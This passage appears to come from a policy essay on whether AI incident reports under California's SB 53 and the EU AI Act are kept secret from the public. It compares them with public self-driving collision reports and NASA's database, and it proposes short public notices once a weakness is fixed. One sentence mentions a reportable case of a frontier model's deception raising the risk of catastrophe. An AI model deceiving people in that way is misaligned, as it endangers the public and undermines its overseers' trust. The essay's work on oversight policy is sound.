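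The first summary could well report no incidents, because Cal OES did not think the Hugging Face break-in met the threshold. A zero could mean that nothing serious happened in 2026, but it could equally mean that the definition is very narrow or that companies failed to file. Cal OES could make the figure more informative by also publishing how many reports fell short of the definition and how many came from the public.

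Companies testing self-driving cars in California must report every collision that causes injury or property damage, even a scraped bumper, to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which posts the reports online under the companies' names. By contrast, a report that a frontier model's deception had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe would not be public.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain, and Article 55 applies the same protection to what model providers submit. The Act does not require the Commission or the authorities to publish individual incident reports. Under Article 73, an authority that receives a report about fundamental rights must pass it to the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies, so somewhat more officials see it.

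Anyone in the EU can also ask the Commission for documents under a 2001 regulation. The Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. It would probably refuse a request for OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports today, because the AI Office is still questioning both companies. In practice the public has depended on what officials choose to say, and they would not give even the date of OpenAI's report on the wiki.

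Keeping reports secret at first has advantages. A company will describe an unfixed weakness more fully if the description stays confidential, and a report on a suicide may contain a dead teenager's most private conversations. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence for future policy, and legislators can still get that evidence from reports the public never reads. These are reasons to remove details and to wait until a weakness is fixed, but not to permanently hide which company had the incident or what kind of harm it caused.

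The public first learned of the incidents in the table of delays from Hugging Face, outside researchers, Australia's prime minister and OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, not from any compulsory report. The most detailed account of how officials handled a report exists because Fatima Payman, an Australian senator, asked for the emails. If OpenAI had filed the same report under SB 53, the report itself would have been exempt from public records requests.

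NASA's programme suggests a workable compromise, because it publishes a selection of its reports in a public database after removing identifying details. Once the harmed organisation had closed the security hole, an AI regulator could publish a short notice giving the company, the model, the date, the kind of system affected and the fix, but not the method. For the Medicare portal, that notice could have appeared on 16 September, the day after the portal went offline. The public would then have learned of the incident eight days sooner, without relying on a prime minister's decision to speak.
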